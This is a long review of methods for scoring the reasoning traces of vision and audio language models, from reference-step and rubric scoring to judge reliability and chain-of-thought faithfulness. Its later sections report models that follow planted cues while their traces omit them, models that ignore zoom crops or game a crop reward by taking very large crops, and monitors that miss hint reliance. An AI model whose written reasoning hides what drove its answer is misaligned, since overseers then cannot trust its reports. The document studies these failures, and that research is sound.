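*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 837 image questions that need reasoning, each with reference steps that a correct solution must include. GPT-4o drafted a solution after seeing the question and the right answer. People then used the draft to write the reference steps, or worked out the solution themselves if the draft was poor. The average question has 4.6 reference steps. Some steps describe the image, and others state conclusions, including the final answer.

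GPT-4o then grades a model's trace as follows:

1. It checks which of the reference steps appear in the trace.
2. It divides the trace into steps and labels each one as a description of the image, a conclusion, or background information such as a general formula.
3. It marks each description and conclusion right or wrong. A step is right if it matches a reference step, follows logically, or fits the annotators' description of the image. Background information doesn't count.

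The results give three scores:

recall = reference steps found in the trace ÷ all reference steps

precision = correct descriptions and conclusions ÷ all descriptions and conclusions in the trace

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the shop's chart, the reference steps might be that the 2024 bar reaches 40, that the 2025 bar reaches 50, that sales rose by 10, and that this is a 25% increase. Three traces that read both bars correctly would score as follows.

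| Calculation in the trace | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 − 40 = 10, and 10 ÷ 40 = 25% | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| 50 − 40 = 10, and 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, an increase of 25% | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0.86 |

The last trace has no errors but loses recall because it never states that sales rose by 10. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues had annotators write out every way of solving a problem, and they calculate recall against the solution that best matches the trace. A trace still loses recall if it uses a valid method that no annotator thought of.

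This could distort a comparison between text and images. Someone looking at the chart might see that one bar is four gridlines high and the other five, and conclude that sales rose by a quarter. That reasoning is sound, but it contains only one of the four reference steps. Nobody would solve the typed version this way, so recall could be lower for the chart even if the reasoning was equally good. Reference solutions for matched items need to include methods that are natural in only one modality.

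For precision, the problem is how to score a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. If a trace wrongly gives the bars' values as 80 and 100, the statement that sales rose by 20 follows from those values but is false. The published rule accepts steps that are "logically correct", so the judge could mark the statement right or wrong. Test designers should decide how to score such steps before they run the test.

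Jiang and colleagues also report precision separately for image descriptions and for conclusions, which comes close to separating grounding from valid reasoning. For a single trace, overall precision must lie between those two numbers, but averages over many traces can fall outside that range. GPT-4o averaged 85.4% overall, higher than its averages for both descriptions (73.3%) and conclusions (81.4%). The separate scores are therefore only a rough guide to where errors arise.

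The 14 models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. The best model's traces contained only about half of the reference steps on average, and the weakest model's contained less than a fifth. The table shows four of the stronger models.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 (on a smaller sample) | 92.0% | 49.3% | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% | 40.6% |
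| QVQ-72B | 80.2% | 50.5% | 62.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 77.3% | 44.2% | 56.2% | 38.6% |

A model can have low recall because it skips steps, or because it goes wrong early and then misses the later reference steps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models with long traces sometimes skip steps on the way to a correct answer, citing QVQ-72B, which answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o but had lower recall. The differences are only 0.4 points in accuracy, or about three questions, and 0.7 points in recall, so this is very weak evidence.

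### Robustness and efficiency

*MME-CoT* has two further groups of scores. The first measures robustness by comparing a model's accuracy when it reasons step by step with its accuracy when it answers directly. Jiang and colleagues call the difference stability on perception questions and efficacy on reasoning questions. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 71.0% on perception questions and rose from 35.5% to 40.6% on reasoning questions, so its stability was −1.0 and its efficacy 5.1.

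The choice of questions may have produced part of this contrast. The researchers first sorted question types into perception and reasoning by checking whether step-by-step prompts helped GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B. People made the final decision on each question, but the perception group probably still contains more questions on which reasoning doesn't help. Five of the 14 models also wrote out reasoning when told to answer directly, which makes their robustness scores unreliable.

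The efficiency scores measure how much of a trace is useful. The relevance rate starts from the share of steps that help to answer the question, which Jiang and colleagues rescale to magnify differences between models:

relevance rate = (share of relevant steps − 0.8) ÷ 0.2

The published rates range from 79.0% to 96.8%. Undoing the rescaling shows that 95.8% to 99.4% of steps were relevant, so the models differed much less than the published rates suggest.

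Reflection quality is the share of a model's rechecks that either correct a mistake or confirm a result in a new way. QVQ-72B scored 61.7%. In a sample of its outputs, 76.0% of the failed rechecks left a wrong conclusion uncorrected, and 1.8% replaced a right conclusion with a wrong one. Models that never recheck their work score 100% by definition, so a model can have a high efficiency average simply because it doesn't check anything.

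### Giving early steps more weight

Wang and Zang (2026), in *RPTS*, developed a score that can count some steps more than others. They treat a trace as a tree that grows from the clues in the image and the text. A conclusion drawn directly from a clue has height 1, a conclusion that builds on it has height 2, and so on. Each step gets a score *s* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w* that depends on its height *h*:

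*w* = λ^|*h*_f − *h*|

total score = Σ(*w* × *s*) ÷ Σ*w*

Here *h*_f is the height that gets the most weight, and λ controls how quickly the weight decreases with distance from *h*_f. In their main experiment, Wang and Zang set *h*_f to 1 and λ to 0.9, which gives the most weight to conclusions drawn directly from the clues.

In the shop example, the two bar readings each have a weight of 1, the increase in units 0.9, and the percentage 0.81. If the model misreads the second bar as 48 but makes no other mistake, its score is 2.71 ÷ 3.71, or 0.73. If it reads both bars correctly but divides by the wrong number, its score is 2.9 ÷ 3.71, or 0.78. An unweighted average would give 0.75 in both cases.

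GPT-4 scores the steps, and on 200 examples its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.095. Wang and Zang used the method to find right answers with poor reasoning. Their 390 problems ask whether a statement is true, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time. Llava-Next-7B's accuracy fell from 62% to 32% after Wang and Zang removed right answers whose traces scored below 0.5. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%.

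In the English version of the test, all 16 models scored lower on conclusions drawn from images than on conclusions drawn from text. GPT-4o scored 0.72 on images and 0.88 on text. Wang and Zang scored image steps by how similar they were in meaning to a reference description, and text steps by how well they followed from their premises. Some of the gap may come from that difference, so the scores are not direct evidence of a modality gap in individual steps. Similarity is also a poor test of numbers, because "the bar reaches 48" may be rated almost identical in meaning to "the bar reaches 50".

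### Criteria written for each question

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria that a good trace should meet. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to grade competition entries. The questions came from MMAR, a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned a solution written by people into five criteria, and GPT-4o decided which of them each trace met. The score for a question is the share of criteria met if the answer is right, and zero if it is wrong.

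One question is about the depth of a well. Someone throws a stone into the well at the moment a person starts speaking, and the sound of the splash arrives eight seconds later. That time includes both the stone's fall and the sound's return, so the well is about 257 meters deep and the correct option is 200–300 meters. One model chose this option, but its trace scored only 0.4.

| Criterion | Met? |
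|---|---|
| Identifies the splash and echo as the important sounds | Yes |
| Finds the eight-second interval | No |
| Uses the formula for a falling object | No |
| Uses the speed of sound correctly | Yes |
| Combines both formulas and chooses 200–300 meters | No |

The model estimated a delay of 2 to 2.5 seconds, multiplied it by the speed of sound and halved the result, leaving out the time the stone took to fall. At 340 meters per second, that calculation gives 340 to 425 meters, so the model's answer doesn't follow from its own numbers. None of the criteria directly tests for this kind of contradiction, so even a score of 0.4 may be too high.

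Ma and colleagues compared the rubrics with a more common method, in which a judge rates the whole trace on a general five-point scale. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini grade 664 traces with correct answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha among the three judges was 0.79 with the rubrics and 0.75 with the general scale. When GPT-4o graded the same traces five times, alpha was 0.92 with the rubrics and 0.91 with the general scale. The improvement is modest, and agreement between judges doesn't show that their scores are correct.

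The researchers therefore also compared GPT-4o's scores with human preferences on 50 pairs of traces.

| GPT-4o's scores | Rubrics | General scale |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the trace that people preferred | 17 | 15 |
| Favored the other trace | 2 | 8 |
| Tied | 31 | 27 |

The rubric scores contradicted people's judgments less often, but they identified the better trace in only two more pairs. With five criteria, only six scores are possible, so ties are common. Rubrics like these are better for comparing averages over many questions than for deciding which of two traces is better.

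### Separating the quality of traces from accuracy

Because wrong answers score zero, a model's total rubric score depends on both its accuracy and the quality of its traces. Dividing the total by accuracy gives the average score of traces that led to right answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this average the Correct Reasoning Score in *Audio-Cogito*. The competition had one track for single models and another for agents, which could combine several models and audio tools. The last column below shows the Correct Reasoning Score for some of the entries.

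| Entry | Rubric score | Accuracy | Rubric score ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, 1st place | 65.3% | 74.0% | 88% |
| Single model, 4th place | 60.6% | 73.4% | 83% |
| Single model, 10th place | 47.8% | 63.6% | 75% |
| Single model, 12th place | 38.9% | 62.6% | 62% |
| Agent, 1st place | 69.8% | 76.9% | 91% |
| Agent, 9th place | 60.3% | 77.1% | 78% |

The single models in 10th and 12th place were almost equally accurate, but one wrote much better traces than the other. The agent in ninth place had clearly worse traces than the winning agent, despite being slightly more accurate. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents reason more soundly than single models, but more than half of the 4.5-point difference in rubric score between the winning agent and the winning single model comes from the agent's higher accuracy.

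A score of 60% on this measure is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a trace can apparently meet many criteria without containing the reasoning that leads to the answer, perhaps by naming the relevant sounds or stating the correct option. In tests by Li and colleagues, a model called Mellow answered 30.0% of the MMAR questions correctly, barely more than the 29.3% expected from random guessing, but its correct answers met 61% of the criteria.

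The measure also covers a different set of questions for each model. A weak model's right answers may come mostly from easy questions, which would raise its average, or include more lucky guesses, which would lower it. For matched text and image items, a fairer comparison would use only problems the model solved in both versions. It would also help to grade traces with wrong answers instead of giving them zero, since a model that reads both of the shop's bars correctly and then divides by the wrong number has still got most of the steps right.

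### Criteria that a model must meet

An average score can hide one serious mistake among several trivial successes. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making some criteria compulsory. The benchmark, from Johns Hopkins University and the AI company StepFun, tests detailed descriptions of images rather than reasoning traces. It has 1,038 images and 10,718 criteria. About four criteria per image cover essential facts, and a description that misses any of them scores zero. The remaining criteria cover details that models often get wrong, and a description that meets all the essential criteria is scored by the share of these it meets.

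This rule is strict because a model that gets each of four essential facts right 95% of the time will get all four right only 81% of the time, if its errors are independent. The best model, Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 70.1%, while GPT-4o scored 12.6%. The best open model, Qwen3.5, scored 61.6%, even though open models often match closed ones on reasoning tests.

The criteria may favor models related to those that helped produce them. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 wrote and revised the reference descriptions, which people then checked, and Gemini 3 Pro turned them into criteria. The two highest-scoring models, Seed-2.0-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash, are from the same families as Seed-1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro. Wei and colleagues discarded any image on which the three models did not reach agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

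Compulsory criteria could still be useful for reasoning traces. In the shop example, a rubric could require the correct values for both bars. The trace that misreads them as 80 and 100 but still reaches the correct answer of 25% would then score zero, whereas an ordinary rubric might give it credit for the calculation and the answer.

### Checking each statement against the image

Reference steps and rubrics require someone to prepare a solution for every question. Uppaal and colleagues developed a method that needs only the question, the image and the trace. A model judge first writes a detailed description of the image, then divides the trace into steps and labels each one as perception or reasoning. It marks each perception step as true or false of the image and doesn't grade the reasoning steps. The main result is the unfaithful perception rate:

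unfaithful perception rate = false perception steps ÷ all perception steps

To validate the method, two of the researchers labeled 300 traces from ThinkLite-VL. The traces averaged 5.7 steps, of which the annotators labeled a little over three as perception steps and 0.6 as false. The researchers then correlated the judges' counts for each trace with the human counts, and considered a correlation above 0.6 acceptable.

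| Judge | Number of perception steps | Number of false steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The better judges could tell which steps were about the image but were worse at deciding whether those steps were true. Claude 4 Sonnet's correlation for false steps varied with the type of question, from 0.73 on visual mathematics to 0.56 on school science. The comparison may overstate agreement because it compares counts, not individual steps. If a judge flags only the second step of a trace and a person flags only the fourth, they count as agreeing.

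Uppaal and colleagues' results for four 7-billion-parameter models on the MMVP perception questions show how little this rate can have to do with accuracy.

| Model | False perception steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |

The model with the most false steps was the most accurate, and the one with the fewest was the least accurate. Having the models rewrite false steps had mixed effects on accuracy. It cut OpenVLThinker's rate of false steps to 2.3% but lowered its accuracy to 47.7%. On HallusionBench, a different set of questions, it cut ThinkLite-VL's rate from 22.0% to 7.9% and raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 64.3%.

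The connection is weak partly because every perception step counts equally, whether or not the answer depends on it. If the model reads the shop's two bars and gets one wrong, half of the trace's perception steps are false. If it also mentions that the chart has two bars, a vertical axis and a title, only a fifth are false, although the misreading affects the answer just as much. The rate also ignores important facts that the model leaves out. To be useful for comparing modalities, the rate should focus on the facts needed for the answer and count missing facts as well as false ones.

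### Can models find the mistake themselves?

Another approach is to give a model a finished trace and test whether it can tell good steps from bad ones. This makes scoring easy, because each question has a known answer. In *PRISM-Bench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2025) used 1,044 visual puzzles with step-by-step solutions. For each puzzle, they picked a step at random and had OpenAI's o3 rewrite the solution from that point on to include an error. People checked that the position of the error was clear. The model being tested sees the puzzle and the altered solution, and has to identify the first wrong step.

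| Model | Found the first error | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| SkyWork-R1V3-38B | 62.3% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| o3 | 47.9% | 25.0% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 34.3% | 28.8% |

Models that solved more puzzles also tended to find more errors (rank correlation 0.62), but there were large exceptions. When only the last step was wrong, models often marked an earlier, correct step as the error.

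A model may be able to spot some planted errors without seeing the puzzle. One altered step concludes that an option is correct "without further checking", which sounds like a mistake whatever the picture shows. Running the test without images would show how often the wording alone is enough to identify the error. The task is also easier than checking a real trace, because the model is told there is exactly one error.

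Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MM-CoT*, instead had models choose the correct one of several short chains of events. Each photograph comes with four chains, each describing a starting condition, an event that follows from it and an outcome. Only one chain both matches the image and is logically sound. Each of the others either contradicts the image or contains an implausible step, so a wrong choice shows which kind of mistake the model failed to notice.

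On the easier set of image questions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 68.1% of the time, GPT-5 63.6% and people 87.6%. On the harder set, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47.8%, GPT-5 44.6% and people 79.8%. Without the image, GPT-5 got 14.6% of the easier questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording doesn't give away the answers and may even make the wrong chains more attractive.

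These results warrant caution for two reasons. A still photograph doesn't show what happens next, so the "correct" outcome is partly a matter of judgment. Some scores also differ between parts of the paper. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 58.0% on the easier questions in the main results but 46.2% in a later comparison of prompts.

Both benchmarks measure whether a model can recognize sound reasoning, not whether it can produce it. A model might spot a misread chart bar in a trace it is given and still misread that bar when it solves the problem itself.

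### How reliable are model judges?

In *PRISM-Bench*, GPT-5 found a planted error in a reasoning trace only about half the time. Grading a trace without a reference solution is much the same task, so a judge of similar ability is likely to miss many real errors. Newer judges are probably better, but the models they grade have improved too. Jiang and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, the reference steps because it couldn't solve many of the questions itself.

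Scoring also depends on what the judge can see. The judges in *MME-CoT* and *PerceptionRubrics* work from written references, so they don't depend on their own reading of the image, but they may be unable to check a true statement about something the references leave out. In Uppaal and colleagues' method, the judge looks at the image, so it can check any statement but may misread the image. If the judge has weaknesses similar to the model's, it may make the same mistake and accept a false step.

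Two models can agree closely without being accurate. Uppaal and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to detect false steps, and it scored 97.8% on a measure that combines precision and recall. But that score was measured against labels from Claude 4 Sonnet, which agreed much less closely with people.

Judge errors are a particular problem in comparisons between modalities, because a judge will probably find it easier to check a statement against text than against a chart. Suppose that 10% of a model's statements are false in both versions of a test. With text, the judge catches 95% of the false statements and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. With charts, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%. The measured rates of false statements would be:

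text: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.4%

charts: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

The model would seem to make more false statements about charts, although the whole difference comes from the judge. If people label a sample of steps from each version, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − share of true statements flagged) ÷ (share of false statements caught − share of true statements flagged)

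For the charts, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%. A simpler precaution is to give the judge the same written facts for both versions, such as the values 40 and 50, so that it never has to read the chart.

When a developer shows only summaries of traces, a judge can't grade the steps that are left out. A summary may omit necessary steps, which lowers recall, or false statements that the model later corrected, which lowers the rate of false steps. It can also make a trace look more efficient by removing failed rechecks. Researchers can ask the model to write out a full solution in its reply, but that solution may differ from the hidden trace. Scores from summaries or written solutions therefore shouldn't go in the same ranking as scores from full traces.

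## Does the written reasoning show what decided the answer?

The written reasoning often doesn't show what decided the answer, even when every step is true and valid. Researchers mainly test this by planting a cue that points to a particular answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In both kinds of test, the influence of images has tended to be harder to find in the reasoning than the influence of words.

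### How the planted-cue test works

Suppose the question about the shop's chart offers 5%, 25%, 60% and 300% as options. The test has three steps:

1. Ask the question as it stands and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option. The cue might be a typed sentence, "I think the answer is 60%", or the same words written in a corner of the chart.
3. If the model switches to 60%, check whether its trace mentions the cue.

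Because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next, a single switch could be due to chance. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) therefore collected ten replies to each version of a question and measured the cue's total effect:

total effect = P(cued answer | cue present) − P(cued answer | cue absent)

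If the model picks 60% in seven of ten replies with the cue and in one of ten without it, the cue's effect is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. About one of those seven replies would probably have picked 60% anyway, so its trace could leave out the cue and still be accurate.

Researchers first tested this on text, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of the best-known results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position on new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

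### The same cue in text and in an image

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) extended the test to images. They used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. A red box marks one object and a blue box the other. They planted three kinds of cue, each with a text form and a roughly corresponding image form.

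| Cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | A typed sentence giving an answer | A hint written over the photograph |
| Mark | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy with helpful cues minus its accuracy with misleading ones. When a model got the helpful version right and the misleading version wrong, GPT-4.1 sorted that model's traces into three groups: those that relied on the cue, those that mentioned it but set it aside, and those that didn't mention it. Only traces that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

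Most models' written reasoning almost never mentioned relying on a cue, however strongly the cue affected the answer. The exceptions were models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Even their reasoning mentioned typed hints more often than hints in the image, and asterisks more often than thicker boxes. It hardly ever mentioned box thickness or the left-right position of the objects.

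The hints are the fairest comparison, because both forms state an answer in words. Asterisks and thicker boxes are less comparable, because asterisks mark an answer while a thicker box only makes an object more prominent. The closed models' traces were also indirect, since OpenAI provided only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to include its reasoning in its reply.

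Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models report a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. Two other sets of photographs fit this idea. When classifying birds as water birds or land birds, all the models often said they had used the background. When deciding whether a celebrity's hair was blond, none said they had used the person's gender, though many mentioned it. Both cues were in the image, so modality alone can't determine whether a trace reports a cue. The researchers acknowledge they have no theory to explain the difference.

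Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found a smaller difference between text and images. They planted written hints in MathVerse problems shown entirely as images, and tested four Qwen models. Moving most hints from the prompt into the image made little difference to how often models followed them, or to how easily another model could tell from the reasoning trace that they had. However, a subtle hint disguised as a debugging message had a clear effect in the image, while its effect in the prompt was too small to measure reliably for most models.

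The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly conflict. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues planted only hints that were in words, whereas the image cues that models mentioned least in the earlier study contained no words. The gap between modalities may therefore depend partly on whether an image cue contains words.

### Detecting a cue without knowing what to look for

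Someone reading a trace in ordinary use doesn't know what cue, if any, influenced the answer. To imitate this, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues gave a monitor, another Qwen model, two tasks. In one, they told the monitor that a hint might be present and asked whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they asked only whether the model being monitored had relied mainly on text or on the image. The problem was in the image, so a model that followed a typed hint was relying on text.

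For traces from models trained to reason, the first task was easier than the second. These traces often mentioned the hint, but within a long, fluent account of the figure. A monitor that didn't know about the hint mistook this for reasoning from the image. The pattern was reversed for models without this training, which mentioned hints less often but wrote short traces that contradicted the image in ways the monitor could detect. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well on the second task as the Qwen monitor, so a weak monitor doesn't seem to be the only problem.

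A contradiction within the trace can also be a warning sign. Balasubramanian and colleagues found traces in which the model reasoned correctly and then switched to the cued answer. In one, it described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue was misleading, and less common with image cues than with text cues.

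### Mentioning a cue while following it

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, show that a model can start to mention cues more often and yet become easier to mislead. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B scenes of colored polygons and asked, for example, what color the eight-sided one was. Each scene also had two cued versions. In one, marks in the image pointed to a wrong option. In the other, a typed hint pointed to the same wrong option. They kept 50 scenes for which the model chose the right color without cues and gave a valid answer in both cued versions.

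The researchers measured two error rates:

targeted-error rate = scenes in which the model chose the cued wrong option ÷ all scenes

silent-failure rate = scenes in which it chose that option and mentioned no cue ÷ all scenes

| | Image cue | Image and text cues |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted errors | 44 of 50 (88%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Silent failures | 40 of 50 (80%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

Adding the text made the model slightly more likely to follow a cue, but far more likely to mention one. An evaluation that counted only the cases where the model followed a cue without mentioning it would have shown a large improvement.

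Most of the new mentions were of the text cue. Of the 49 traces with targeted errors under both cues, 40 mentioned the text cue and eight mentioned the image cue, including five that mentioned both. The other six mentioned neither. A single score for mentioning any cue would hide this difference, so a comparison between modalities needs a separate score for each cue.

Changing the prompt could also make the model mention cues more often without making it follow them less. When the researchers asked the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent failures fell from 6 to 0 on 40 polygon scenes, but targeted errors stayed at 39. When they told the model that a typed hint came from an earlier annotator who might be wrong, silent failures fell from 39 to 5 on 49 scenes, but targeted errors stayed at 43.

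The results varied for other models and for a second task, which asked about recolored objects in photographs. The table shows the number of scenes, first with the image cue alone and then with both cues.

| Task | Model | Scenes | Targeted errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8, then 24 | 2, then 0 |
| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31, then 33 | 4, then 0 |
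| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15, then 16 | 7, then 11 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19, then 57 | 19, then 49 or 50 |
| Photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0, then 8 | 0, then 2 |
| Photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12, then 27 | 12, then 14 |
| Photographs | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8, then 24 | 7, then 23 |

Targeted errors rose in every row, but silent failures fell in only two. Smaller tests of closed models also gave mixed results. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna made targeted errors on 19 of 22 questions about the style or similarity of pictures and never mentioned a cue. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made targeted errors on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 made only two targeted errors on 49 photographs.

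The main result is a counterexample to the idea that more mentions mean fewer errors, but the samples are too small to show how common the pattern is. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point rise in Qwen2.5-VL's targeted errors is 2 to 18 points, but it includes zero after a correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers also chose this comparison as their main one after the fact. The fall in silent failures is much clearer, with an interval of 56 to 80 points. The open models had only 4 to 9 billion parameters and were tested on scenes they had already solved without cues, which for Qwen2.5-VL meant only half of the 100 polygon scenes.

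The experiment also can't show that mentioning a cue causes a model to follow it, or that text cues are stronger than image cues. The typed hint strengthened the case for the wrong option and was also easier for the model to mention. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't check whether the model could identify the marks when asked about them, so the model may have left them out because it never recognized them as a cue. A fairer comparison would use one cue of equal strength in each modality and include that check.

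### Changing the trace itself

Researchers use planted cues to test whether a trace leaves something out. They can also test whether the answer depends on what the trace contains, by changing the trace and having the model answer again. Lanham and colleagues developed several such changes for text in 2023, including cutting traces short and adding mistakes. Zhang used the same idea in the experiment with overlapping shapes, where open models mostly followed their own earlier description after the image had changed.

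Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut reasoning traces off at successive points and had models answer from the partial traces. On MathVerse, Qwen3-VL models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they received more of their traces. The accuracy of models without this training changed little, which suggests that they had largely settled on an answer before writing most of the trace.

To see whether this depended on modality, the researchers compared answers given before and after reasoning on MathVerse's different versions:

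net gain = (wrong answers corrected ÷ answers wrong at first) − (right answers overturned ÷ answers right at first)

If reasoning corrects 20 of 40 wrong answers and overturns 6 of 60 right ones, the net gain is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. For the Qwen3-VL reasoning models, the gain was largest when most of the information was typed and shrank as it moved into the image. For models without reasoning training, the gain was largest when everything was in the image. The InternVL3.5 reasoning models had modest gains in every version. These comparisons are imperfect because a model's initial wrong answers may be on different problems in each version.

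### Traces that contain images

Some newer models can zoom in on part of an image while they reason, which adds the cropped picture to the trace. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, based their answers on the crops. In one condition, they replaced each crop with a different part of the image and left the words unchanged. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o add mistakes to the words. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two benchmarks that ask about small details in large images.

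| Model | Benchmark | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −1.1 | −13.1 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | +0.1 | −9.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −0.6 | −3.2 |

All four changes from mistakes in the words were statistically significant, but none of the changes from wrong crops was. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the crops. They blame the training, which rewards models for including crops even when they show nothing useful. GPT-4o rated the crops as supporting the model's answer in only 26% of Pixel-Reasoner's traces on V* Bench.

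The original crops may still have influenced the answers, despite these results. The model still had the full image, and any words it had written after seeing the right crop remained in the trace. If it had zoomed in on the shop's 2025 bar and written "50", replacing the crop would leave that number in the trace. The two changes may also differ in strength, because a mistake in the words can directly suggest a wrong answer, while a wrong crop may only remove evidence.

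Liu and colleagues then trained a model with a reward for useful crops:

reward = accuracy + format + α × *s* × *m*

Here *s* is 1 if another model can answer the question from the crops alone and 0 if it can't. The term *m* is the average number of image tokens in the crops across a group of replies, divided by the number in this reply, so smaller crops get a higher reward. The weight α is between 0 and 1. Without *m*, the model learned to take very large crops, sometimes of the whole image.

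With the full reward, wrong crops lowered accuracy on V* Bench by 3.7 points, a statistically significant drop. Mistakes in the words lowered it by 17.8 points, so the words still had much more effect. The share of traces whose crops were enough to answer the question rose to 76%, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. Better crops did not consistently raise accuracy.

*Reliable Thinking with Images* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some wrong answers on similar benchmarks to poor crops. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't change the crops, so a difficult image could have caused both the poor crop and the wrong answer.

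### Changing the traces of audio models

Audio models show a similar pattern. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) changed the reasoning traces of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni in four ways. Paraphrasing a trace almost never changed the answer, so the models weren't relying on its exact wording. Cutting the trace short, adding mistakes or replacing it with meaningless text changed the answer much more often.

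The traces were less closely tied to the recordings. When the researchers replaced a recording with silence, Audio Flamingo 3 often still described sounds. On one benchmark, a judge gave its new traces an average rating of 3.65 for how closely they matched the originals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it couldn't hear anything.

Mousavi and colleagues also added a voice that repeated a wrong answer, no louder than the original recording. On questions about animal sounds, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25%. The voice was a planted cue, but they measured only whether answers and traces changed, not whether the traces mentioned it. They also didn't run a text version of the same problems, so the results don't show whether traces are less faithful for audio than for text.

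### A trace can work by giving away the answer

Another weakness of tests that change a trace is that the model may just copy the answer, which traces usually state or strongly imply. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this on 50 photographs with misleading cues. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B different pieces of text before it chose an answer.

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
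| None | 0 of 50 |
| The model's trace from the version with cues | 3 of 50 |
| Its trace from the version without cues | 30 of 50 |
| Only its answer from the version without cues | 38 of 50 |
| Its trace from the version without cues, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

The answer alone worked better than the whole trace, and the trace barely helped without the answer. The edited traces contained mostly general remarks about how to approach the question, so this result doesn't show that reasoning is useless. But it does mean that a changed answer after an edit is not enough to show that the model followed the reasoning. A better test would change a step, such as one that gives the height of a bar, and leave the answer out of the trace.

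### Does leaving out a cue make a trace unfaithful?

An answer can also depend on a trace that omits the real reason for it. If the title "Sales up by a quarter" leads a model to read the bars as 40 and 50, editing those numbers in the trace may change its answer, even though the trace never mentions the title.

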